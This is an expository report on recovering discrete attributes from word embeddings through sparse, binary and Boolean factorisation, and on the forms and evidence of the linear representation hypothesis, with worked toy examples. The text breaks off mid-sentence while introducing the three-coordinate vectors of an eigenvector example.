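# Recovering Discrete Concepts from Word Embeddings: Sparse and Boolean Decomposition and the Linear-Representation Assumption

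## Words as vectors, and the symbols sought in them

A word embedding is a vector, or list of real numbers, that represents a word. Software learns the numbers from large collections of text, without a dictionary or human labels, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. A vector for *queen* may have 300 coordinates, but usually no single coordinate records that a queen is female or royal, even if both facts affect the vector as a whole. Several methods try to recover such facts by rewriting each vector as a combination of separate parts that a person could name.

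### From counts to vectors

The idea behind embeddings comes from linguistics. In the 1950s, Joos, Harris and Firth noticed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. For example, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* both occur near *eye* and *examined*. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this "distributional hypothesis" with *ongchoi*, a word borrowed from Cantonese. Someone who doesn't know the word will guess that it is a leafy green if they see it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty*, where *spinach* and *chard* also occur.

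The simplest way to represent words as vectors is to count how often each word in the vocabulary appears near each other word, for example within four words on either side. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, *cherry* has *pie* nearby 442 times and *computer* twice, while *digital* has *pie* nearby 5 times and *computer* 1,670 times. These counts form a table in which each row is the vector for one word. The vectors are unwieldy because they have as many coordinates as the vocabulary has words, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most of the coordinates are zero.

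Raw counts also give too much weight to common words, since *the* occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word $w$ and a context word $c$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Suppose a text yields a million word-context pairs, of which 1,000 involve $w$ and 2,000 involve $c$. By chance, we would expect the two to occur together twice. If they occur together 16 times, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the words occur together less often than chance predicts. Pairs that never occur are a problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common fix, positive PMI, sets every negative value to zero. Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*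 offers an intuition for this: people easily think of words that go with *Canada*, such as *snow*, but find it much harder to think of words that don't, such as *desert*.

Modern embeddings are much shorter than these rows, typically a few hundred coordinates, almost none of them zero. Two methods of producing them appear throughout the literature. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two models behind the word2vec software. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. The most popular way of training skip-gram, negative sampling, comes from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013). Every word gets two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its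 role as a context. For each word-context pair that occurs in the text, the software draws $k$ random contexts as decoys. Training then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add up) rises for the real pair and falls for the decoys.

Levy and Goldberg worked out where this process settles. If a pair occurs $a$ times in the text and one expects it $b$ times among the decoys, the best value $x$ for its dot product satisfies $e^x = a/b$. In the example above, with $k = 5$, there are 16 real occurrences against 5 × 2 = 10 decoys, so $x$ is log 1.6, which equals log 8 minus log 5. In general,

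$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c}=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

So word2vec's vectors approximate a table of PMI values, although word2vec never builds one. The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough coordinates to fit every pair independently. A few hundred coordinates are too few for that, and training fits frequent pairs better than rare ones.

The second method, GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), starts from the table of co-occurrence counts. It fits vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. It minimises the squared error, skipping pairs that never co-occur and giving frequent pairs more weight, up to a ceiling of 100 co-occurrences. The paper's argument for logarithms starts from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities, which already reflect the difference between a solid and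 a gas before any vectors are trained. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely, while the ratios for *water* (1.36) and *fashion* (0.96) are close to 1.

### Distributed codes and symbolic ones

Long before word2vec, *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) described two ways for a network to represent concepts. A local representation gives each concept its own unit, while a distributed representation spreads each concept over many units, or coordinates, each of which helps represent many concepts. One benefit of a distributed representation is that it generalises automatically. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like onions also rises, because the patterns for the two apes overlap. A network with local representations would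 need an added mechanism to generalise in this way.

The individual coordinates of a word vector are hard to interpret. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on English Wikipedia and compared them with 110 human-made word categories. Words for jobs average 0.38 on coordinate 221, but this average doesn't distinguish them, because the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 there. On coordinate 57 the same words average 0.44 against a general average of −0.05, so that coordinate does carry some information about jobs. Car words on coordinate 133 have nearly the same average as the whole vocabulary but less than half the spread (a standard deviation of 0.15 against 0.35). A category can therefore show up in the average on some coordinates and in the spread on others.

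There is no reason to expect training to align attributes with coordinates. Applying the same rotation to all the word and context vectors changes their coordinates but leaves every dot product the same. The word2vec and GloVe objectives depend on the vectors only through dot products, so the rotated embedding scores exactly as well as the original.

A symbolic representation instead lists what is true of a word: *queen* is a noun, singular, human, female, royal. Dictionaries work roughly like this, and so does WordNet, a lexical database that lists a word's separate senses (for *mouse*, a rodent and a device that moves a cursor) and records relations such as one thing being a kind of another. Smith (2023), in the lecture slides for *Natural Language Processing (CSE 517)*, calls the situation "a mismatch" because theories of language mostly deal in symbols and categories, while the learning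 algorithms work best on continuous data.

Although WordNet already exists, researchers try to recover symbols from vectors partly to save labour. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, describes building such knowledge bases as extremely slow, whereas embeddings come from raw text. Symbols also have uses that dense vectors lack. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) points to error analysis, since a developer can look at which discrete features were present when a program went wrong and see what caused the error. A list of attributes also supports logical queries, such as a search for words that are royal and not female, and a person can check it entry by entry.

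Word vectors may not contain the symbols being sought. Hinton and colleagues gave some reason to hope that they do, since they saw distributed codes as a way of implementing symbolic schemes such as semantic networks, not as rivals to them. But they added that the symbolic description might capture only the coarse features of what the network does. In *Unsupervised Learning of Categorical Structure*, Alleman and Fusi (2024) asked whether it is possible to detect and recover categories in a continuous code, and answered that "it sort of is."

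### Directions times codes

Most of the methods share one form, matrix factorisation. Put the vectors for $n$ words side by side as the columns of a table $X$, with one row per coordinate. Then look for two other tables whose product comes close to it:

$$X \approx WS$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction, a vector that stands for one attribute, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Each column of $S$ is the code for one word, a list of coefficients that specify which directions make up the word's vector and how strongly each contributes. To rebuild the vector, one multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds the results. Notation and terminology vary between papers. For example, *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019) uses "factors" for directions and "activations" for coefficients.

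Recovering concepts from word vectors requires a second factorisation. In the first, which Levy and Goldberg analysed, word2vec splits a table of word-context associations into word vectors and context vectors. The aim of the second is to split the word vectors into components that people can interpret.

The methods differ mainly in the values they allow in $S$. If any number is allowed, standard linear algebra finds the best-fitting $W$ and $S$ for a given number of directions, but nearly every word then uses nearly every direction, and the codes are no easier to read than the original vectors. Sparse decomposition requires most of the coefficients to be zero, so each word uses only a few directions, in varying strengths. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, more than 90% of the entries are zero. Binary decomposition allows only 0 and 1, so a word either has an attribute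 or lacks it. Boolean decomposition also replaces addition with logical OR, so the table it decomposes must itself contain only zeros and ones.

None of these procedures names the factors it finds. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* notes that the meaning of each factor is unknown in advance, and a person has to work it out, usually from the words in which the factor is strongest. Writing $X$ as $WS$ already assumes that attributes are directions and that they add, which is one version of the linear-representation assumption.

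### Four words in two dimensions

A made-up vocabulary of four words, small enough to check by hand, shows what such a factorisation looks like when it succeeds:

| Word | Vector | Base | Royal | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| king | (3,2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | (0,3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | (2,4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three directions are a base (1,1), which all four words share, a royal direction (2,1) and a female direction (−1,2). *King* is base plus royal, (1,1) + (2,1) = (3,2). *Queen* takes all three, (1,1) + (2,1) + (−1,2) = (2,4). In matrix form, with the words in the same order as in the table,

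$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&0&2\\1&2&3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&-1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each coordinate depends on more than one attribute, so this is a small example of a distributed code. Being royal adds 2 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second, while being female subtracts 1 from the first and adds 2 to the second. The dictionary is also overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions (three) than the space has dimensions (two).

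Because the attributes add, arithmetic on the word vectors works. Subtracting *man* from *king* leaves the royal direction, and adding that to *woman* gives (3,2) − (1,1) + (0,3) = (2,4), which is *queen*. In real embeddings the match is looser. Mikolov and colleagues report only that the vector for *King* minus *Man* plus *Woman* is closest to that of *Queen*, and they exclude the question's words from the search when they test such analogies.

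The toy example also shows why the restrictions on $S$ matter. If the directions are instead (1,0) and (0,1), and each word's code is its coordinates, the fit is perfect and uses fewer directions than before, but the codes don't identify royalty or sex. Ruling out this answer requires a constraint on the codes, such as allowing only zeros and ones.

The problem is the same with real data, but much larger. The embedding has hundreds of dimensions and may cover hundreds of thousands of words. Both the directions and their number are unknown, and any $W$ and $S$ we find will reproduce the vectors only approximately.

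### Words, sentences and hidden states

The vectors described so far are static, which means that after training each word has one fixed vector wherever it appears. *Mouse* has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the cursor device. If word vectors are sums of attributes, that vector must include the attributes of both senses, so it is not an error for a decomposition to find both "animal" and "computer hardware" in it.

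A sentence embedding is one vector for a whole sentence. The simplest kind is the average of the word vectors, which *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* uses to classify film reviews and questions. Other systems train a network to produce the vector directly. Averaging keeps the same directions, but the coefficients are no longer limited to zeros and ones. In the toy vocabulary, the average of *king* and *woman* is (1.5, 2.5), or base plus half of royal plus half of female. The average of *man* and *queen* is the same point, so the average doesn't show which word was royal.

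Hidden states are the intermediate vectors that a language model computes as it processes text. The model starts with a static vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes it through a series of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding tokens. Each layer produces a new, contextual vector for every position in the text, so *mouse* has a different vector in a sentence about cheese than in one about a laptop.

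The equation $X \approx WS$ carries over to all of these, but the contents of $X$ differ. For static embeddings, $X has one column per word and is complete once training ends. For hidden states, it has one column per token occurrence, so a researcher can collect as many columns as computing resources allow, and must also choose which layer to take them from. The theory is harder to carry over, because the link between dot products and PMI depends on how word2vec scores its pairs, and a hidden state several layers into a network results from many further operations, some of them nonlinear. Evidence that attributes add in one kind of vector is a reason to look for additive attributes in another, but each kind still needs its own test.

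## What the linear-representation assumption says

Researchers usually call the assumption behind these methods the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Google Scholar counts, 2 new papers used the name in 2022 and 447 did in 2025. The name now covers several different claims, and a set of vectors can satisfy one but not another.

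### Four claims under one name

Additivity is the claim already built into $X \approx WS$. For a single word with vector $x$, directions $a_i$ and coefficients $z_i$, it says that

$$x \approx z_1a_1+z_2a_2+\dots+z_ma_m$$

The toy vocabulary satisfies this exactly.

Linear readability is about getting the attributes back out. It requires a probe for each attribute, a vector $b_i$ whose dot product with $x$ gives the attribute's value. For a yes-no attribute, it is enough that the dot product exceeds some threshold $t_i$ exactly when the word has the attribute:

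$$b_i\cdot x>t_i \iff z_i=1$$

In the toy vocabulary, the probe (−1,2) gives 1 for *man* and *king* and 6 for *woman* and *queen*, so any threshold between 1 and 6 picks out the female words.

The shared-subspace claim concerns pairs of words that differ in one attribute. The differences should all point the same way, though their lengths may vary:

$$x_{\text{queen}}-x_{\text{king}}=\alpha v,\qquad x_{\text{woman}}-x_{\text{man}}=\alpha' v,\qquad \alpha,\alpha'>0$$

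The intervention claim is about what a model does with its vectors. If $x$ is a hidden state and $v$ a direction for *female*, then adding more of $v$ should make female words more likely in the output and leave unrelated attributes, such as the language, as they were:

$$P(\text{female}\mid x+cv)\ \text{rises with}\ c,\qquad P(\text{French}\mid x+cv)=P(\text{French}\mid x)$$

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the condition on unrelated attributes "causal selectivity". A static word vector has no output, so the nearest equivalent is that *king* plus the female direction is close to *queen*.

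Some of these claims can hold when others fail. If *queen* were at (4,6) instead of (2,4), the probe (−1,2) would give 8 and still classify it as female, and the probe (2,1) would still pick out the royal words. But *queen* minus *woman* would be (4,3), while *king* minus *man* is (2,1), so royalty would no longer have a single direction, and the on-off codes would no longer add up to the right vectors.

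Additivity can also hold without readability. Suppose each word has only one coordinate, and being plural adds 1 to it while being royal adds 2. The four kinds of word sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the attributes add and each position corresponds to one code. But the plural words are at 1 and 3 and the singular ones at 0 and 2, so no single threshold separates them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that researchers have often treated additivity and readability as equivalent.

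### All features, or some of them

The claims also differ in scope. Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two versions in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. ("Feature" is the usual word in this literature for what this report calls an attribute.) He considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding many features that are directions doesn't show that the rest are.

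A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have reported several, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Lewis Smith also gave a more general reason for doubt. A system can behave as if it knows something without storing it anywhere. For example, a chess program may choose a move because it has searched 200 moves ahead. The choice then comes from the whole search, and there may be no vector that records why the move is better.

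The weak version is much harder to refute. It claims only that some features are directions, so finding one that isn't doesn't disprove it. Evidence for it also doesn't carry over to new cases. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which one group studied by turning *king* into *queen* and another by looking at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a direction for one is not evidence of a direction for the other, and new language models keep replacing the ones that researchers have tested. In later comments on his essay, Lewis Smith conceded that the evidence he had in mind showed little more than that at least one thing is a direction. He also thought that he should have been bolder about the strong version and titled the essay "is wrong".

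The weak version is therefore probably true, but it is of little use to someone with a particular embedding and a particular list of attributes, because those attributes may not be directions in that embedding.

### Tying the claim to a case

Lee and colleagues propose to make the hypothesis testable by attaching it to a specific model, a location in the model (such as a layer), a feature and a dataset. A feature is linearly represented there if some weights $W$ and constant $b$ predict it well enough:

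$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ is the vector for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error the researcher will accept. For a yes-no attribute, the average error can be the share of wrong predictions. Static word vectors have no layers to choose from, so a claim only has to specify the embedding, the attribute and the list of test words.

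They call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from its use. A probe may find that a hidden state contains the sex of the person in a sentence, but later layers may not use that information, so a probe alone can establish only formation. To show use, a researcher has to change the representation and check that the model's output changes accordingly. Much of the literature conflates the two.

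The proposed definition covers readability and intervention but not additivity. An attribute can pass the test for formation even if the vectors are not sums of attribute directions, as in the example with *queen* at (4,6). So passing the test doesn't justify a method that writes $X$ as $WS$.

Lee and colleagues also complain that the hypothesis is often used as a slogan. They list nearly 40 papers that rely on it to justify a method, and 17 that report examples for or against it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of techniques for reading and altering hidden states, describes the approach as "built upon" the hypothesis. Results from such methods still stand as observations, but it is hard to know whether a linear method was the right choice without testing the assumption or comparing the method with nonlinear ones.

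*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes additivity with sparse codes, meaning that each vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, and derives predictions from it. It tests them with sparse autoencoders, networks with one hidden layer that learn to reproduce vectors from a few active hidden units. If the assumption holds, the set of directions is unique under certain conditions, and larger autoencoders should keep the directions that smaller ones find. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 hidden units had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 units. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard linear method without sparsity. These results support additivity better than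 a successful probe would, although about 30% of the features didn't persist, and matching directions don't show that a model uses them.

### The Othello case

Whether a network appears to represent something linearly can depend on which features researchers look for, as a network trained on Othello shows. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes on its hidden states to label every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks, did well. This suggested that the model represented the board in nonlinear form. According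 to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the nonlinear probes mislabeled 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained network.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for black and white scored between 62.2 and 75.0%, depending on the layer, while always guessing a square's most common state scores 61.8%. Linear probes for mine and yours scored 90.9% at the lowest layer and reached 99% in the middle of the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, from 90.8 to 99.5%.

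The two labellings contain the same information if we know whose turn it is. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The product $m \times t$ then gives the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. If the hidden state has one direction for $m$ and another for $t$, a linear probe can read either, but no weighted sum of the two equals their product, which a nonlinear probe can compute. The 75% ceiling fits this explanation. Over a full game, a little under half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would score about 73%.

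Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states to change the owner of one disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The mine/yours directions therefore pass the tests for both formation and use.

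Under the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, the claim about black and white can be false for this model and the claim about mine and yours true, without contradiction. But the researchers found the successful labels after the first ones had failed, which raises a general problem for the hypothesis. If a linear probe fails, one can always look for another description of the feature under which it succeeds. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and either description is reasonable because the law of gravity uses the square.

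If one could take any direction and define a feature as whatever it measures, the hypothesis would be true by definition. The mine/yours labels avoid this problem because they follow from the record of the game without reference to the hidden states, the rules treat both players alike, and the steering experiment could have failed. A relabelling that meets none of these conditions is much weaker evidence. Similarly, when a probe for a dictionary attribute fails on a word embedding, a closely related attribute may still be readable, but researchers have to specify it and then test it on words not used to choose it.

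### Reading, steering and angles

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how shared directions, probes and steering fit together at the end of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a context vector $\lambda$, and it has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$. When comparing two words, everything else cancels:

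$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If all the male-female pairs differ along one direction, the dot product of $\lambda$ with that direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that can vary from pair to pair, so a shared subspace implies a form of readability. By the same equation, adding a steering vector $v$ to $\lambda$ changes the log-odds by $v\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, so $v$ needs a positive dot product with the gender direction. It also needs a zero dot product with the direction of every attribute that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Park and colleagues call such attributes causally separable. Gender and language (English or French) are causally separable because all four combinations exist (*king*, *queen*, *roi*, *reine*).

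Separable attributes need not be perpendicular, because training doesn't fix the angles between word vectors. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, all the dot products between words and contexts stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But in the toy vocabulary, the royal direction changes from (2,1) to (4,1) and the female direction from (−1,2) to (−2,2), so they are no longer perpendicular. The same rescaling works in word2vec, which also scores words only against contexts.

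This kind of stretching preserves additivity, readability and shared directions, because the directions and probes can change along with the vectors, but it doesn't preserve angles and cosines. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) draws this distinction in general terms, describing the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

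Park and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing how they measure angles. Their causal inner product is a substitute for the dot product under which causally separable attributes are perpendicular. They assume that such attributes are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and then use

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, the covariance matrix of the word vectors, records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the stretched toy vocabulary, the coordinates have variances 5 and 1.25 and no covariance. The product of the royal and female directions is therefore (4 × −2)/5 + (1 × 2)/1.25 = −1.6 + 1.6 = 0, and they are perpendicular again. Under this inner product, the direction for reading an attribute and the direction for steering it also coincide. Other choices meet the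 same conditions, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for picking one.

The derivation depends on the formula for next-word probabilities, so it covers only the last layer, just before the model compares the context with the words. Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in other layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering worked best at layer 15, and nobody has a good explanation of why. Lee and colleagues also link reading to steering at any layer by pointing out that adding $\alpha v$ to a vector raises its dot product with $v$ by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$. But this is true of any vector $v$, so it can't show that the model's behaviour will change.

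The theory also needs pairs of opposites, so it doesn't cover attributes such as being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to such attributes and tested it on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, still at the last layer.

The experiments in both papers found separable attributes to be nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can produce the effect even for attributes that aren't separable. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence of meaningful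 structure, though the objection doesn't affect the theorems or the evidence that word pairs share directions.

### More directions than dimensions

Because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, an embedding could also hold more attributes than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition. At most 300 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 300 dimensions, but far more can be nearly so. The cosine between two random unit vectors in that space averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.06.

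Suppose a word has ten active attributes, each with a coefficient of 1, and we probe along the direction of another attribute that it lacks. The result should be 0, but it is actually the sum of ten small cosines, which partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. Its typical size is $\sqrt{10}\times 0.058$, or about 0.18. An attribute that is present gives a result near 1, so a threshold of 0.5 will usually separate present attributes from absent ones.

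Probes that are usually right may still make too many errors when the dictionary is large. If the interference roughly follows a bell curve, it exceeds 0.5 about three times in a thousand. With a dictionary of 10,000 attributes, the probes would give around 30 false positives, along with the ten attributes the word does have.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions it takes to avoid such errors altogether. Let $m$ be the number of attributes, of which at most $k$ are active at once. Their results, which leave out constant factors, assume that additivity holds exactly:

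| How the attributes are decoded | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | $k\log(m/k)$ | |
| One linear probe per attribute | $k^2\log m$ | $(k^2/\log k)\,\log(m/k)$ |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse codes from few measurements. Among the codes that reproduce the vector exactly, the nonlinear decoder finds the one with the smallest sum of coefficients, so it can rule out attributes that merely resemble the active ones. A linear probe tests each attribute separately, so its output includes interference from the other active attributes. The total error stays below $\varepsilon$ if every cosine between two attribute directions is below $\varepsilon/k$, and random directions achieve this once the number of dimensions is around $k^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$.

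Because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, the number of attributes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number active at once, $k$, has a much larger effect. Doubling it roughly doubles the dimensions that a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples them for linear probes. For ten active attributes out of 10,000 and errors below 0.5, the formula in the proof gives random directions at least an even chance of working in about 15,000 dimensions. This guarantee covers every possible combination of ten attributes, so a 300-dimensional embedding could still work well on the combinations that real words have, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The lower bound for linear probes applies even when attributes are only on or off.

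These bounds require each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other attributes, but the directions themselves don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. For example, the directions (1,0) and (1,1) are only 45 degrees apart, but the probes (1,−1) and (0,1) read their coefficients perfectly. Garg and colleagues show that the directions can even be almost parallel, provided the vectors can be long enough. The vector that writes an attribute into the embedding can therefore be quite different from the one that reads it out.

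### What each method needs

A method that rebuilds vectors by adding up directions has a linear decoder, so it assumes additivity. It can find the coefficients in any way, including a slow search through combinations. A sparse autoencoder also has a linear encoder, which computes each coefficient with one weighted sum followed by a simple cut-off, so it assumes readability as well. Garg and colleagues prove that such a cut-off doesn't significantly increase the number of attributes a layer can store.

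| Method | What it does | Version of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse decomposition | Searches for a few directions that add up to each vector | Additivity, with few active attributes per word |
| Binary decomposition | Adds directions with coefficients of 0 or 1 | Additivity, with each attribute contributing the same vector to every word that has it |
| Boolean decomposition | Combines zero-one patterns with OR | No additivity; if the table comes from thresholding real vectors, the thresholded values must reflect the attributes |
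| Sparse autoencoder | Encodes with weighted sums and a cut-off, then adds directions | Additivity and linear readability |
| Linear probe | Predicts an attribute that the researcher has chosen | Linear readability |
| Word analogies | Adds the difference between two words to a third | Shared subspace, with differences of similar length |
| Steering | Adds a direction to a hidden state | Intervention |

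## Why word vectors add up, and how well they do

Word2vec and GloVe are not trained to make vectors add up, so if *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, the cause must be how often words occur near each other in the text.

### From products to sums

Suppose *gown* is 4 times as likely to appear near a royal word as near a similar word that isn't royal, and 5 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. Then it is 4 times as likely to appear near *king* as near *man*, and 5 times as likely to appear near *woman* as near *man*. If the two influences are independent, they multiply, so *gown* is 20 times as likely to appear near *queen* as near *man*. Taking logarithms of these ratios turns the multiplication into addition, so *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 1.39 − 0 + 1.61 = 3.00, which is log 20, the value for *queen*, whereas the same sum on the raw ratios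 gives 4 − 1 + 5 = 8 instead of 20.

The same holds for any context word $c$. If royalty multiplies its probability by $r(c)$ and being female multiplies it by $f(c)$, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c)+\log r(c)+\log f(c)$$

The whole PMI row for *queen* is therefore the row for *man* plus a royal row and a female row. Word2vec and GloVe compress such rows into a few hundred coordinates. If the context vectors are held fixed, the word vector that fits a row with the least squared error is a linear function of that row, so the vector for a sum of rows is the sum of their vectors. This holds only approximately in practice, because both methods fit some word pairs more closely than others.

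Several theories start from this idea, which they state in terms of ratios:

$$\frac{P(c\mid\text{king})}{P(c\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{P(c\mid\text{man})}{P(c\mid\text{woman})}$$

The analogy would be exact if the two ratios were equal for every context word and the embedding had enough coordinates to reproduce the full PMI table. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out that this leaves open how closely the ratios have to match, how many coordinates are enough, and whether some analogies appear before others.

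In 2016, Arora and colleagues proposed an explanation that models a text as a random walk through a space of meanings. Each word has a hidden position in this space, and words with nearby positions tend to occur together. If the space looks the same in every direction, the dot product of two word vectors matches their PMI, and small departures from the ratio rule have little effect. Korchinski and colleagues object that such symmetry would make every dimension of the PMI table equally strong, whereas the strengths vary widely in real text. The theory also doesn't explain why attributes would organise the space, even though the strongest dimensions of real PMI tables correspond to the relations found in analogies.

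### A model with on-off attributes

Korchinski and colleagues start from the attributes instead. In their model, a word is just a list of $d$ yes-no attributes, and each of the $2^d$ possible lists is a word. To get the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, one takes the probability expected by chance and multiplies it by one factor for each attribute:

$$M(i,j)=\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}P^{(k)}\big(\alpha_i^{k},\alpha_j^{k}\big)$$

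Here $\alpha_i^k$ is +1 if word $i$ has attribute $k$ and −1 if it doesn't. In the simplest case, each attribute belongs to half of all words. The factor is then $1+s_k$ if the two words agree on the attribute and $1-s_k$ if they disagree, where the strength $s_k$ is between 0 and 1.

Take the four words of the toy vocabulary, with a strength of 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. *King* and *queen* agree on royalty but not on gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

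| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The four entries at the top left are the gender factors (1.2 and 0.8) times 1.5, and the four at the top right are the same gender factors times 0.5. A table with this block structure is a Kronecker product:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.8\\0.8&1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

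The embedding consists of vectors whose dot products approximate this table, and the table's eigenvectors provide them. An eigenvector is a pattern of scores, one per word, that changes only in scale when the table multiplies it. The scale factor is its eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the table, so the best embedding with $K$ coordinates uses the $K$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues. For a Kronecker product, both the patterns and the eigenvalues are products of those of the small tables:

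| Pattern | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue, ratios | Eigenvalue, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −0.66 |
| Royal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.20 |
| Female | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Royal × female | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

To get a word's coordinate, one scales the pattern to length 1 and multiplies the word's score by the square root of the eigenvalue. If the embedding of the ratios has two coordinates, it records royalty but not gender, so *man* and *woman* have the same vector, as do *king* and *queen*. With three coordinates, the vectors are:

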